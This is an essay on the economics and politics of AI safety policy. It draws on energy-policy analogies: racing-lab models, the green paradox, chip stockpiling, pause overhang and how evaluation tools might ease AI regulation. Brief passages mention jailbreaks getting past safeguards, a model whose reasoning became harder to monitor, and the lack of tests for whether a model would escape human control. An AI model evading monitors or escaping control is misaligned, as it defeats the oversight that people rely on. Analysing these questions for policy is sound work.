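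*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the offset with a model in which three labs race to develop AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Each lab initially devotes half its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and the race carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. The 75% figure is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it as an illustration.

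Each lab compares the costs and benefits of arriving a month later. Delay gives safety research longer to work, but it postpones the lab's profits and helps its rivals. A lab accepts another month only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, roughly the monthly risks added together, by at least

N · r + κ · (N − 1) · π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how far a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), the threshold is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for every lab, no lab could get ahead by hurrying, and the best rule for the labs as a group would use a threshold of only 0.25%.

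Suppose safety research becomes more productive. Each month of delay then removes a larger share of the remaining hazard, but there is less hazard left to remove. At the racing pace, the second effect is slightly stronger, so the benefit of another month of delay falls below the threshold and the labs speed up.

| Productivity of safety research (baseline = 1) | Computing power racing labs use for capability research | Risk if labs had stayed at 50% | Risk after labs adjust | Risk under a common rule |
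|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 95% | 85.7% | 89.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 61% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

In the last three rows, the labs race faster, which offsets 26% to 34% of the safety gain. This rebound is substantial but far from backfire. In the top row, raising productivity from 0.75 to 1 instead makes the labs slow down, which adds to the safety gain. They slow down because when safety research is unproductive, waiting achieves little, so they were already racing as fast as they could.

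The common rule in the last column is extremely strict. At baseline productivity, it limits capability research to 0.06% of computing power and lengthens the race from 18 months to 69. A milder rule, which delays arrival by at most a year, cuts the risk to 47%, close to the 44% that the labs reach if safety research becomes twice as productive and nobody limits their speed. In this model, then, better safety research can reduce risk about as much as a modest limit, even after labs compensate by taking more risk, but far less than a strict one.

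The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gan fitted the importance of winning so that the labs would choose to use half their computing power for capability research, and he doesn't let them choose how much to use for safety. In the model, if a rule raised the safety share from 5% to 25% at every lab, the labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and risk would fall only to 54%. Real companies also need computing power to serve customers, which the labs in the model have no financial reason to do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) explores how the price of computing power can change the way developers divide their spending between safety and performance.

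Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion with a different model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, expressed as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is some risk whenever the more advanced company is above the level that safety knowledge can handle, and none otherwise.

If both companies keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β), where α is the gain from a company's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a disaster could end them. Pacing is at least as good for both companies when the hazard from racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate, is at least

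(1 − g) · (α − β)

Suppose α − β is 4% a year. If safety advances at half the companies' top speed, the companies are better off pacing when the hazard is at least 2% a year. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, a hazard of 0.4% a year is enough. Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because the companies give up less growth by waiting.

The companies still might not wait, because either could gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain. But when the hazard is low, racing remains stable even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance. When the hazard is intermediate, either outcome is possible.

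The companies that keep pace do build more capable systems when safety improves, as Trammell's developer does. Their extra capability adds no risk, however, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that enough safety work makes a given level of capability completely safe. Trammell instead assumes that any extra capability adds some risk, which seems closer to the truth for misuse, since testers have found ways around the safeguards of every system AISI has examined. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more plausible for some specific dangers, such as help with building a weapon, when the model lacks the necessary knowledge.

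There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. If companies behave the same way, a shared safety advance may do the least good at companies trying to catch up. However, a simplified game played by volunteers is weak evidence about how large companies behave.

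### Releases that depend on safeguards

Recent releases suggest that companies show restraint in what they sell, even if they are developing models as fast as they can. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Claude Fable 5, and it offers Mythos, the version with lighter safeguards, separately. A company with no interest in restraint would have little reason to offer two versions.

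The safeguards thus allowed Anthropic to release a more dangerous underlying model to the public. This could be risk compensation, but the same facts fit a more favourable explanation. An outsider can't tell which is right from the release alone, because the answer depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model would cause 10 units of expected harm without safeguards and 1 unit with them. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept selling a weaker model that caused 0.5 units, the safeguards increased expected harm by 0.5 units. If it would otherwise have released the new model unprotected, perhaps because a rival was about to launch something similar, they prevented 9 units.

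Anthropic's retraining of its biology classifier, which made Fable 5 more useful within months, is equally ambiguous. If the new classifier only stopped blocking harmless questions, users benefited with no loss of safety. If it also let through a few more dangerous answers, Anthropic gave up some of its safety gain. The published fall in diverted requests doesn't show which happened, because it doesn't measure harm.

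GPT-6 Astra is not a simple case of a developer taking more risk because safety had improved. OpenAI released it even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, but the model had also become harder to jailbreak and was flagged less often for misbehaviour. Nobody has a reliable way to combine these changes into an overall measure of safety, so we can't tell whether OpenAI released a more capable model because safety had improved or even though it had worsened.

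A company that took more risk because of a safeguard might still have acted responsibly. People rightly fly more now that flying is safe. In Gan's model, labs under a common rule also speed up slightly when safety research improves, and their risk still falls. Taking more risk in response to a safeguard is a problem for society mainly when the extra harm, including harm to outsiders, exceeds the extra benefit. A company's release decision shows only how the company itself weighs the two.

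Better evidence would require companies to record their release plans before testing a new safeguard. A company could tell an independent auditor which model it would release, to whom and when, if the safeguard failed the test. The auditor could later compare that plan with the actual release. Companies might misstate their plans to look cautious, but over many releases the comparisons would give a rough measure of how much safety they had traded for capability.

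## Do announced future limits speed up development beforehand?

Companies can also respond to a rule before it takes effect. If a government announces that limits on frontier AI will begin in two years, developers have two years to train and release whatever the limits will forbid. Such a rush would be a drawback of restriction that spending on safety might avoid. Energy economists have studied the same problem in coal and oil markets, where they call it the green paradox.

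### Sell now or later?

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made the best-known version of the argument in *Public policies against global warming* (2008). He objected that climate policy concentrated on the people who burn fuel and neglected its owners. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel today and invest the profit, or leave the oil in the ground and sell it later. By Sinn's figures, a barrel sold for about $65 in 2006 and cost about $10 to produce. At 5% interest, the $55 profit would earn $2.75 in a year, so waiting pays only if the owner expects the price to rise by more than that. A tax due next year reduces what the owner will receive then, which makes selling now more attractive.

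Suppose that owners have 100 units of fuel to sell over two periods, and that the price in each period is 100 minus the quantity sold. There is no interest and extraction is free. Owners move sales towards the better-paying period until both pay the same, so they sell 50 units in each at a price of 50. Then the government announces a tax of 20 per unit in the second period. Owners now shift sales until

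100 − q₁ = 100 − q₂ − 20

where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities sold in each period. They sell 60 units now and 40 later, and keep 40 per unit in both periods. The tax has increased today's emissions by a fifth without reducing the total.

Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Policy | Extraction cost | Sold now | Sold later | Left in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 or 45 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
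| Tax of 20 later | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Tax of 20 in both periods | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Tax of 20 later | 45 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| Unlimited clean energy at a price of 30 later | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Unlimited clean energy at a price of 30 later | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45 |

A tax that starts immediately and stays the same gives fuel owners no reason to sell sooner. When extraction costs are high, a tax announced for later still increases early sales, but it also leaves some fuel in the ground because owners would lose money extracting it.

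The last two rows show a second route to the paradox. The prospect of cheap clean energy also threatens future fuel sales, so innovation policy can give owners the same reason to sell early. Sinn's 2007 working paper lists increasing subsidies for replacement technologies among the policies that could make warming worse. However, Sinn assumed that no clean source would ever substitute well enough to cap the price of fossil fuel. If clean energy becomes cheaper than extracting the fuel, as in the last row, owners abandon nearly half of it.

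### Producers may invest less instead

Sinn's owner has fuel ready to sell, but real oil companies must first spend heavily on wells and platforms that take years to pay for themselves. If they expect demand to fall, they may not build them. *The End of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) models both responses, selling sooner and investing less, in a world where demand for oil declines to roughly zero over 75 years.

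The decline reduces total oil production by 27.1%. Producers who see it coming cut their initial investment by 2.0%, so an expected decline reduces total production by 4.8% more than an unexpected one. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pump more in the near term because their reserves are cheap to extract and valuable to hold. Owners of shale wells, which pay back quickly and are not scarce, barely react. Kellogg finds that the rush to pump early would outweigh the cut in investment worldwide only if investments paid back even faster than shale wells and reserves were scarce everywhere, which he considers unlikely.

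Investment data support the same conclusion. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) estimates that climate policies reduced investment by publicly traded oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. But this estimate leaves out the many state-owned producers that are not publicly traded, and Kellogg expects the rush mainly among state-controlled producers in the Gulf.

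### What happened before real limits

The US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, became law in November 1990 but did not begin until 1995. This gave mine owners four years to sell high-sulphur coal before the cap made it less attractive. *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012) found that coal for immediate delivery cost about 9% less in 1990–1992 than in the previous three years, after adjusting for factors such as coal quality and transport costs. The discount on high-sulphur coal also grew by about 40%. Both changes fit Sinn's theory, although comparing prices before and after the law cannot rule out every other cause.

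Cheaper coal did not cause much extra burning. Di Maria and colleagues compared the older, dirtier plants that the cap would cover first with other plants in the same states, and found no significant difference in how much coal they bought. Most plants bought coal on contracts averaging about ten years, so they could not easily benefit from lower prices. Plants that bought more than 40% of their coal outside such contracts did respond, buying roughly 14% to 17% more than the other plants in the first phase. But the first-phase plants did not switch to dirtier coal, and on the open market they moved towards cleaner coal.

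The other main tests concern the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but the effort collapsed in the Senate in 2010. *Green expectations* (Lemoine 2017) found that the price of coal for future delivery rose unusually after the collapse. That makes sense if coal owners no longer needed to rush to sell before a cap took effect. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have increased emissions by over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010.

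That result depends on knowing when traders learned of the bill's failure. *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) points out that the estimated chance of a climate law fell by 5 percentage points on each day of the weekend before, then rose by almost 5 on the Monday that Lemoine studied. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was also unfolding that week.

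Norman and Schlenker instead used 20 months of daily data from a prediction market, where people bet on whether the United States would have a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. A contract paid a dollar if it did, so a price of 40 cents implied a 40% chance. On days when the chance rose, oil prices tended to fall. In the May 2024 draft, going from no chance to certainty reduced the price of oil for delivery over the next two years by 3.4%. If a 1% fall in price increases consumption by 0.6%, as they assume, world oil use would have risen by about 2%.

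The timing is fairly convincing evidence that expectations about the law affected oil prices. Many of the biggest changes in the odds came from political negotiations scheduled well in advance, and changes in tomorrow's odds did not predict today's oil price. The effect on consumption is less certain, because Norman and Schlenker calculated it from prices rather than observing it. In weekly data, oil in storage tended to fall when the odds rose, as their theory predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant.

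Their study also gives little support to the second route. News about renewable-energy policy was associated with significantly higher oil prices in the May draft but had no significant effect in the December revision. Support for clean energy might encourage oil owners to sell early, but it might also persuade them that strict limits are less likely. These effects would at least partly cancel out.

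### How large is the rush beside the benefit?

An extra 2% of world oil use is about one week's consumption a year. Waxman-Markey aimed to cut US emissions 83% by 2050. The United States used roughly a fifth of the world's oil when the bill was proposed, so if its oil use had fallen in proportion, it would have saved about 17% of world consumption. One year of that saving would more than offset about eight years of the extra 2%.

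This comparison makes the bill look too good if other countries would have burned the oil that Americans no longer bought. In the simple theory that Norman and Schlenker use, owners eventually sell all their oil, so a limit only delays emissions. But it leaves out extraction costs and long-lived investments, which are the main reasons to expect some oil to stay in the ground.

A failed bill can still cause a rush, without delivering the benefit of a limit. Norman and Schlenker estimate that the Waxman-Markey debate increased oil consumption by about 8 million tonnes, roughly one day of world use. Lemoine's figure of 12 million tons of carbon dioxide is less than 0.05% of a year's global emissions. These increases are too small to be a good reason not to propose limits. Limits that would do little good, or that take effect only after a very long wait, are harder to defend.

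### AI has no fixed stock

Sinn's reason for hurrying does not apply to AI, because a developer that sells more AI services this year does not have fewer to sell next year. If anything, a developer resembles the owner of a shale well, since it has to earn most of a model's revenue early, before newer models replace it. Kellogg's model suggests that such a business would not speed up or slow down much. Data centres and power supplies take longer to pay for themselves, so the prospect of limits might discourage companies from building them.

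A rush can happen even without a fixed stock. Di Maria and colleagues cite a model by Smulders and co-authors in which people who expect a future policy start investing in physical capital beforehand. In the model, more capital means more pollution, so emissions rise before the policy starts. AI companies might hurry because a rule exempts existing models, because they want a lead before the rule locks in their relative positions, or because they expect to lose access to chips.

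### Exempting existing models

Exempting existing equipment has weakened energy policy before. In the 1970s, the United States set strict sulphur limits for new coal plants but largely exempted old ones. Owners responded by keeping old boilers running longer, so emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped.

On 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the European market by then. A company could therefore gain up to two years by launching a model just before the duties began.

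OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get extra time to comply. Either the model was not ready or the extra time was not worth much to OpenAI. The second explanation is plausible, because the European Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, and OpenAI would have to comply for its later models anyway. One launch is little evidence about other companies. A release shortly before the deadline would also be weak evidence, since companies time releases to compete with each other too. The best evidence would be a company's internal schedule from before it learned of the deadline.

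The exemption for high-risk systems, such as some that employers use to screen job applicants, lasts longer. If a system is already in use when these rules take effect, the Act generally covers it only if its design later changes significantly. This could repeat the problem with old boilers. An employer might keep an outdated system to avoid the rules, or a developer might put off a safety improvement. The danger is smaller for frontier models, since customers usually want the latest model.

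### Buying chips before a ban

The clearest AI example of hurrying before a rule is Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China, and Nvidia began selling China a slower version, the A800. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024, partly because they feared further controls. The United States extended its restrictions to the A800 in October 2023.

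Some of these orders would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had raised companies' demand for chips worldwide. The orders helped only if the chips arrived in time, and the new rules put the 2024 deliveries in doubt.

Chips that do arrive before a ban can remain useful for years. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, another chip that the October 2023 rules had barred from export to China. This shows that a ban on sales can leave a lot of computing power in use, though not that DeepSeek bought the chips in a hurry. Chips lose value as better ones appear, which normally discourages hoarding, but a ban on the better ones weakens that disincentive.

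### Would a pause cause a later jump?

Opponents of a pause in AI development often argue that unused computing power would build up during the pause. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train a much larger model, with less warning of its dangers.

Suppose that developers' computing power doubles every year and a rule freezes the size of training runs for two years. When the freeze ends, developers could train a model with four times as much computing power as the last one. Without the freeze, they would have reached that size on the same date, but would first have trained an intermediate model that might have revealed a problem.

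The jump would probably be smaller than this. Companies that can't use chips for larger training runs have less reason to buy them, just as Kellogg's oil producers have less reason to drill. If computing power grew by only 40% a year during the freeze, developers would have about half as much at the end as they would otherwise, and the jump would be twofold. Many chips would also be in use serving customers, so moving them to training would reduce revenue. And a short pause, like the two-week halt to some training that OpenAI announced in August 2026, leaves little time for hardware to build up.

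If research continues during a pause, developers could afterward combine two years of new training methods with two years of new chips, which would make the jump larger. They would still be no further ahead than they would have been without the pause, unless it led researchers to work harder on efficiency. It might, because a limit on computing power makes efficient methods more valuable.

A government can prevent a sudden jump by raising the limit in steps and requiring tests at each one. In the example, doubling the limit every six months would spread the fourfold increase over at least six months and allow a test of the intermediate model. This works only if someone still controls how the pause ends. If an international agreement collapsed, several countries might use their accumulated computing power at once. A pause needs a plan for ending it. But if safety researchers can use the time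 well, the risk of a jump is a weak argument against pausing.

### Making it pointless to hurry

The easiest exemption to fix is the one for existing models. A government could exempt only models that were on the market when it first published its proposal, so that launching a model after that date would not earn an exemption. It could also make the exemption expire, and expire sooner for the most dangerous models. Companies may find it unfair to have a rule applied to models they have already released, but they would still have time to comply.

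Whether companies speed up also depends on how the limit is defined. If a rule lets each company keep whatever capability it has reached by a certain date, every company has a reason to reach more before then. A fixed ceiling that is the same for every company and covers existing models removes that incentive. Similarly, a limit on large training runs applies to hoarded chips as well as new ones, whereas a ban on chip sales leaves existing stocks alone, which gives companies a reason to stockpile beforehand.

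Shorter notice leaves less time to rush, but also less time to prepare. Companies may need months to build safeguards, and governments may need as long to find testers. One compromise is to require companies to submit compliance plans well before the limit takes effect. Under the Acid Rain Program, some states required power companies to get their plans approved in advance. Di Maria and colleagues found that first-phase plants in those states seem to have acted cautiously by using cleaner coal before the cap began.

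Governments also need to be careful when announcing subsidies, because buyers may wait for them. A hospital that expects a grant for security software next year may put off buying it this year. Governments can avoid this by making the grant cover purchases from the day they announce it.

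## Did cheap clean technology make emission limits easier to pass, and could safety tools do the same for AI?

Cheap clean technology might help a government pass an emission limit, even if it can't replace one. In the invented power market where coal power costs 5 cents a unit and clean power costs 7, a rule that forces everybody off coal adds 2 cents to the cost of each unit. If subsidies bring clean power down to 5.5 cents, the same rule adds only half a cent, so fewer people have a reason to fight it.

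Subsidies may also create supporters for emission limits. A coal company knows what a carbon price would cost it and can afford lobbyists, while the benefits go to billions of people who each gain too little to organise. A subsidised solar company has owners and workers who would benefit directly from stricter rules on coal. Jonas Meckling and colleagues made this argument in *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, a 2015 article in Science.

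According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions had adopted carbon pricing before 2013. Nearly two-thirds of them had first introduced either a quota for renewable power or a feed-in tariff, which guarantees a price for renewable power.

This evidence is suggestive, but it leaves out the places that supported renewables and never priced carbon. As an invented example, suppose that 36 of 100 places that supported renewables later priced carbon, and so did 18 of 50 places that didn't support them. Two-thirds of the 54 adopters would have supported renewables first, but the support would have made no difference, because 36% of each group priced carbon. The cases also may not be independent. If the count includes each member of the European Union, about half of the 54 adopted carbon pricing through a single joint decision.

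### How one policy can prepare the way for another

*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) gives a broader theory of how weak policies can lead to strict ones. An earlier version, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017), lists four barriers to strict policy: high costs, opposition from those who would lose, government agencies without enough expertise, and the worry that other countries will do nothing. An early policy can lower one of these barriers, making a stricter policy possible later. It can also raise one, for example if a subsidised industry fights to keep its subsidy when a carbon price would be cheaper for everyone else.

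To show that an earlier policy led to a stricter one by lowering a barrier, a researcher has to identify the barrier, explain how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. Pahle and colleagues acknowledge that these causal links are very hard to establish.

Opposition to a clean technology may be fiercest when the technology has just become good enough to compete, rather than weakening steadily as costs fall. *The political logics of clean energy transitions* (Breetz, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) divides the learning curve into three stages. At the top, clean technology is expensive and rare, so a subsidy threatens nobody's business. In the middle, it starts taking sales from established companies, which fight back. At the bottom, it sells without subsidies but may still need new power lines, storage and market rules.

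### From German tariffs to a tighter European cap

Legal Planet's *Germany's Role in Climate Policy* (2023) recounts that Germany set its first climate target in 1990, aiming to cut carbon emissions by 25–30% from their 1987 level by 2005. It began paying extra for renewable power at about the same time. The larger programme came after 1998, when the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government. The Greens wanted to tax pollution, but the Social Democrats had close ties to heavy industry and the coal unions. The coalition's 1999 energy tax exempted coal and gave energy-intensive companies discounts of up to 80%.

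The coalition disagreed much less about subsidies. Its Renewable Energy Act of 2000 guaranteed prices for renewable electricity and set a target of 12% of supply by 2010. The main industry federation objected, so the government spared energy-intensive companies the cost and left other consumers to pay. In 2002, the environment minister took over responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had traditionally favoured the established energy companies.

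The bill grew quickly once people installed large numbers of solar panels. The surcharge on electricity rose from 3.59 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2012 to 5.27 cents in 2013. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year went from paying about €126 to €184. The government responded by changing how it set the payments, and from 2017 it used auctions. By 2016, more than 2,100 companies, which together used about a quarter of Germany's electricity, paid a reduced surcharge or none. Pahle and colleagues think these concessions probably helped the programme survive. Germany raised its renewable targets several times while the programme ran.

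Meanwhile, the EU was building its carbon market, which requires power stations and factories to hold an allowance for each tonne they emit. *Starting low, reaching high?* (Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, 2020) traces how the market became stricter.

| Year of decision | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Each government sets its own cap and gives away almost all the allowances; trading starts in 2005 |
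| 2009 | A single EU cap applies from 2013 and falls by 1.74% of a fixed baseline each year; power companies generally have to buy their allowances |
| 2015 | From 2019, a reserve withdraws 12% of the allowances in circulation a year when there is a large surplus |
| 2018 | From 2021, the cap falls by 2.2% a year; the reserve withdraws 24% a year until 2023 and then starts cancelling allowances |

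After the last of these reforms, the price of an allowance rose to between €20 and €30. A further reform in 2023 nearly doubled the pace at which the cap falls, to 4.3% a year starting in 2024.

### Did the tariffs cause the tightening?

Leipprand and colleagues interviewed 19 policymakers and other experts and concluded that support for renewables helped the carbon market by making it cheaper to cut emissions and giving power companies a way to earn money from clean electricity. Much of the European power industry now supports a strict carbon price.

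The alliance Meckling expected was much slower to appear. Renewable energy companies and environmental groups did not back the carbon market when it began, partly because they saw it as a threat to their subsidies. Seven of the interviewees described the supporters of the two policies as rivals. Around 2014, Britain and some other countries offered to accept a strong carbon target if the EU dropped its renewable energy target.

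Some of this rivalry had a technical cause. Under a fixed cap, a new German solar farm frees allowances that a coal plant elsewhere can buy, so total emissions may not fall. Opponents of renewable subsidies used this "waterbed effect" to argue that the subsidies were pointless. The 2018 reform weakened their argument, because the reserve can now cancel some of the surplus. More recently, the renewable industry has begun campaigning for a high carbon price, which makes renewable power more competitive.

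The carbon market also had advantages unrelated to solar panels. Governments gave industry free allowances, so companies lobbied for more of them instead of opposing the whole system. Early prices were so low that warnings of economic ruin were hard to believe. Officials learned from the first years that national caps encouraged each government to favour its own companies, and they willingly let the EU set the caps instead.

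The evidence supports the claim that cheap renewables helped emission limits pass, but not that they were necessary or the main cause. Eleven of the 19 interviewees were German, which may have biased the account, and we can't observe what would have happened in the 2000s without the German tariff.

### When cheap clean power did not protect climate policy

Ohio is a clear counterexample. In 2008, its House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that required utilities to supply a growing share of renewable power. Within a few years, the utilities were losing money on old coal plants and wanted customers to cover the losses. Cheap renewable power would have undercut their case. Although wind power was already competitive with coal in Ohio, according to Breetz, Mildenberger and Stokes, the state weakened its renewable requirement and abolished the part reserved for solar. It also changed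 the rules on how far turbines must stand from neighbouring property, which all but stopped new wind farms.

In Arizona, opposition to solar power grew as it spread. The state's largest utility raised no major objection in 2008 to a rule that credited households for the solar power they sent to the grid. It had 900 such customers at the start of 2009 and nearly 16,000 by 2013. In 2012, it campaigned for anti-solar candidates to the commission that regulates it, and they won. The commission then ended $40 million a year in solar incentives and introduced monthly charges for solar customers.

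Generous subsidies can also turn a government against its own policy. As solar panel prices fell, Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic were slow to reduce their subsidies, so investors made large profits at the expense of consumers or taxpayers. The governments then cut support abruptly, in some cases for projects already built, and many workers lost their jobs. Leipprand and colleagues report that the experience made governments less willing to accept stricter European rules on renewables. In 2014, EU leaders agreed to drop the binding national targets.

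Renewable companies had more success in California, where they helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure that would have largely repealed the state's climate law. But they had unusual help, because California pays public-interest groups for their work in hearings before its utility regulator, and a series of scandals and accidents had weakened the utilities politically.

Clean energy companies also did less to pass more recent laws than the theory suggests. For *Building Winning Climate Coalitions*, Trachtman, Inal and Meckling interviewed 32 people about the strong climate laws that Colorado, Illinois and New York passed after Democrats won full control of all three states in 2018. Environmental groups led the campaigns, while clean energy companies mostly focused on clauses that affected their own business. Electric utilities and industrial unions mattered more, because they had often blocked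 such laws but now stayed neutral or supported them in return for economic benefits. Cheap clean power probably made this easier, since a utility can close a coal plant and own a wind farm instead. But the study looked only at states that Democrats controlled, so it can't separate the effect of cheap technology from the effect of the election.

Former opponents may also want money more than rules. *The Decarbonization Bargain* argues that carbon-intensive industries that can cut their emissions have begun to join green groups in demanding more public spending. That spending would help pay for clean technology but wouldn't necessarily lead to emission limits.

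### Could cheaper checks lead to AI rules?

In February 2026, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that people with technical skills can contribute most to AI governance by building technology that makes rules workable. He co-founded Transluce, a research organisation that makes tools for examining AI systems, so he has a professional interest in the conclusion.

He describes two ways technology can help. The first is measurement. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detecting them, he says, and the EU has introduced methane standards for imported fuel. The second is lower cost, and his examples include solar power and pasteurised milk. Subsidised milk depots first showed that people would buy safe milk, commercial investment then made it cheaper, and governments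 eventually made pasteurisation compulsory.

Milk pasteurisation is the better precedent for most AI safety work because it makes a risky product safer instead of replacing it. It eventually became mandatory, and the rule was easier to accept because the treatment was already cheap. However, milk drinkers had a strong personal reason to want safe milk, whereas many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people who never bought it.

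Steinhardt thinks careful evaluation of AI agents is still too expensive to become routine. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, often spends months of staff time on one set of tests, because it has to pay people to attempt the same tasks and read through what the AI did. He wants to automate much of this work. He also proposes confidential audits for companies that fear losing trade secrets. An auditor could run tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that lets a program use a model's weights without letting anyone copy them. Cryptographic methods could also let a company prove a claim about its training without revealing the details.

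Release delays and the risk of leaks probably deter the largest developers from accepting outside evaluation more than the cost does. If ten evaluators each cost $300,000 a year and work for six months, the bill is $1.5 million, a tiny expense for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. Faster tests would reduce the delays, and confidential audits would reduce the risk of leaks. Cheaper tests would mostly help smaller developers and make it practical to check every update.

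Measurement may be the harder part. Once a satellite has detected a methane leak, the site's operator can't easily dispute it. But tests meant to measure the same AI safety property often rank models differently, so a company whose model fails one test can reasonably point to another where it did better.

### Did the tools or the duties come first?

Europe made testing AI models a legal duty before standard tests were ready. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Steinhardt points out that reproducible sets of tests are still lacking, so developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act asks for independent outside evaluators but excuses developers that search early and can't find qualified ones.

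California's law is less demanding. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they do not have to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, leaving time for an auditing industry to grow, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. A separate proposal, AB 1405, would have required auditors to register with the state and meet standards of conduct.

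Governments have imposed energy and climate rules before the means to meet them existed, with both good and bad results. When the European carbon market began, governments lacked reliable data on individual companies' emissions, but they quickly built the necessary systems during the trial period. The results were worse in the US, where Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring fuel companies to use 16 billion gallons a year of cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from plants such as switchgrass, by 2022. Nobody had yet produced the fuel on a commercial scale. The environmental regulator had to waive up to 97% of the requirement in the early years, and companies still paid penalties for failing to buy fuel that was not available.

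The difference is that engineers already knew how to measure carbon dioxide, while cheap cellulosic ethanol needed an invention. AI evaluation includes both kinds of problem. Testers can already measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards against biological misuse, so a legal duty to run such tests could quickly lead to hiring the staff and developing the routines to do it well. But nobody has a dependable test for whether a very capable model would escape human control, so a duty to pass one now might result in paperwork or repeated waivers.

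The AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods, so researchers who improve those methods also raise the legal standard, without a new vote. This works only if the regulator keeps up with the research and is willing to say that an old test is no longer good enough.

### Would auditors campaign for stricter limits?

Evaluation firms have a reason to support compulsory evaluation because it would bring them customers. The European carbon market suggests that they could matter even if they stay small. Leipprand and colleagues found that the market created a community of specialists in government, companies, research institutes and campaign groups who wanted it to work better, though their other interests differed. Steinhardt's essay is a modest sign of something similar in AI. He runs an evaluation organisation and argues that good evaluation would make the law easier to enforce.

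But while a solar company gains when a rule closes a coal plant, an auditor loses a customer when a rule stops a company from building a model. Auditors are therefore likely to support testing, reporting and certification, and much less likely to support a cap on capability or a long pause. They may also avoid criticising the developers that pay them, unless the law requires someone else to choose the auditor.

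Developers with strong safeguards might be more powerful supporters of safety standards. Trachtman and colleagues cite research showing that even a polluting company can profit from a climate rule that costs its dirtier competitors more. Similarly, a developer whose model is hard to jailbreak would gain from a minimum standard that a rival with weak safeguards could not meet. It would have little reason, though, to support a standard stricter than its model already meets.

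### Using a safeguard as an argument against limits

Norway shows how a promised safety technology can help get a harmful project approved. In the 2000s, its governing coalition disagreed over a new gas power plant for the Mongstad oil refinery. The Labour prime minister, Jens Stoltenberg, settled the dispute by promising to capture the plant's carbon emissions. Between 2007 and 2012, the government invested over $850 million in carbon capture research at Mongstad and a second site. Builders finished the gas plant on time. In September 2013, the government abandoned the full-scale capture facility after the state auditor criticised its rising costs.

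AI companies could make the same kind of promise about alignment research. A developer might argue that it should be allowed to train a more capable model now because better safeguards will be ready by the time they are needed. Safeguards that already work can support a stronger argument against limits. For example, if the new classifier that Anthropic trained before it brought back Claude Fable 5 works as reported, a longer suspension would have done little more to counter the technique that prompted the export controls.

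Lawmakers have also considered offering AI developers weaker liability in exchange for safety checks. As proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries. This could persuade developers to accept checks they would otherwise resist. But it would also weaken their reason to do more than the certificate requires, and private certifiers might compete for customers by setting looser requirements.

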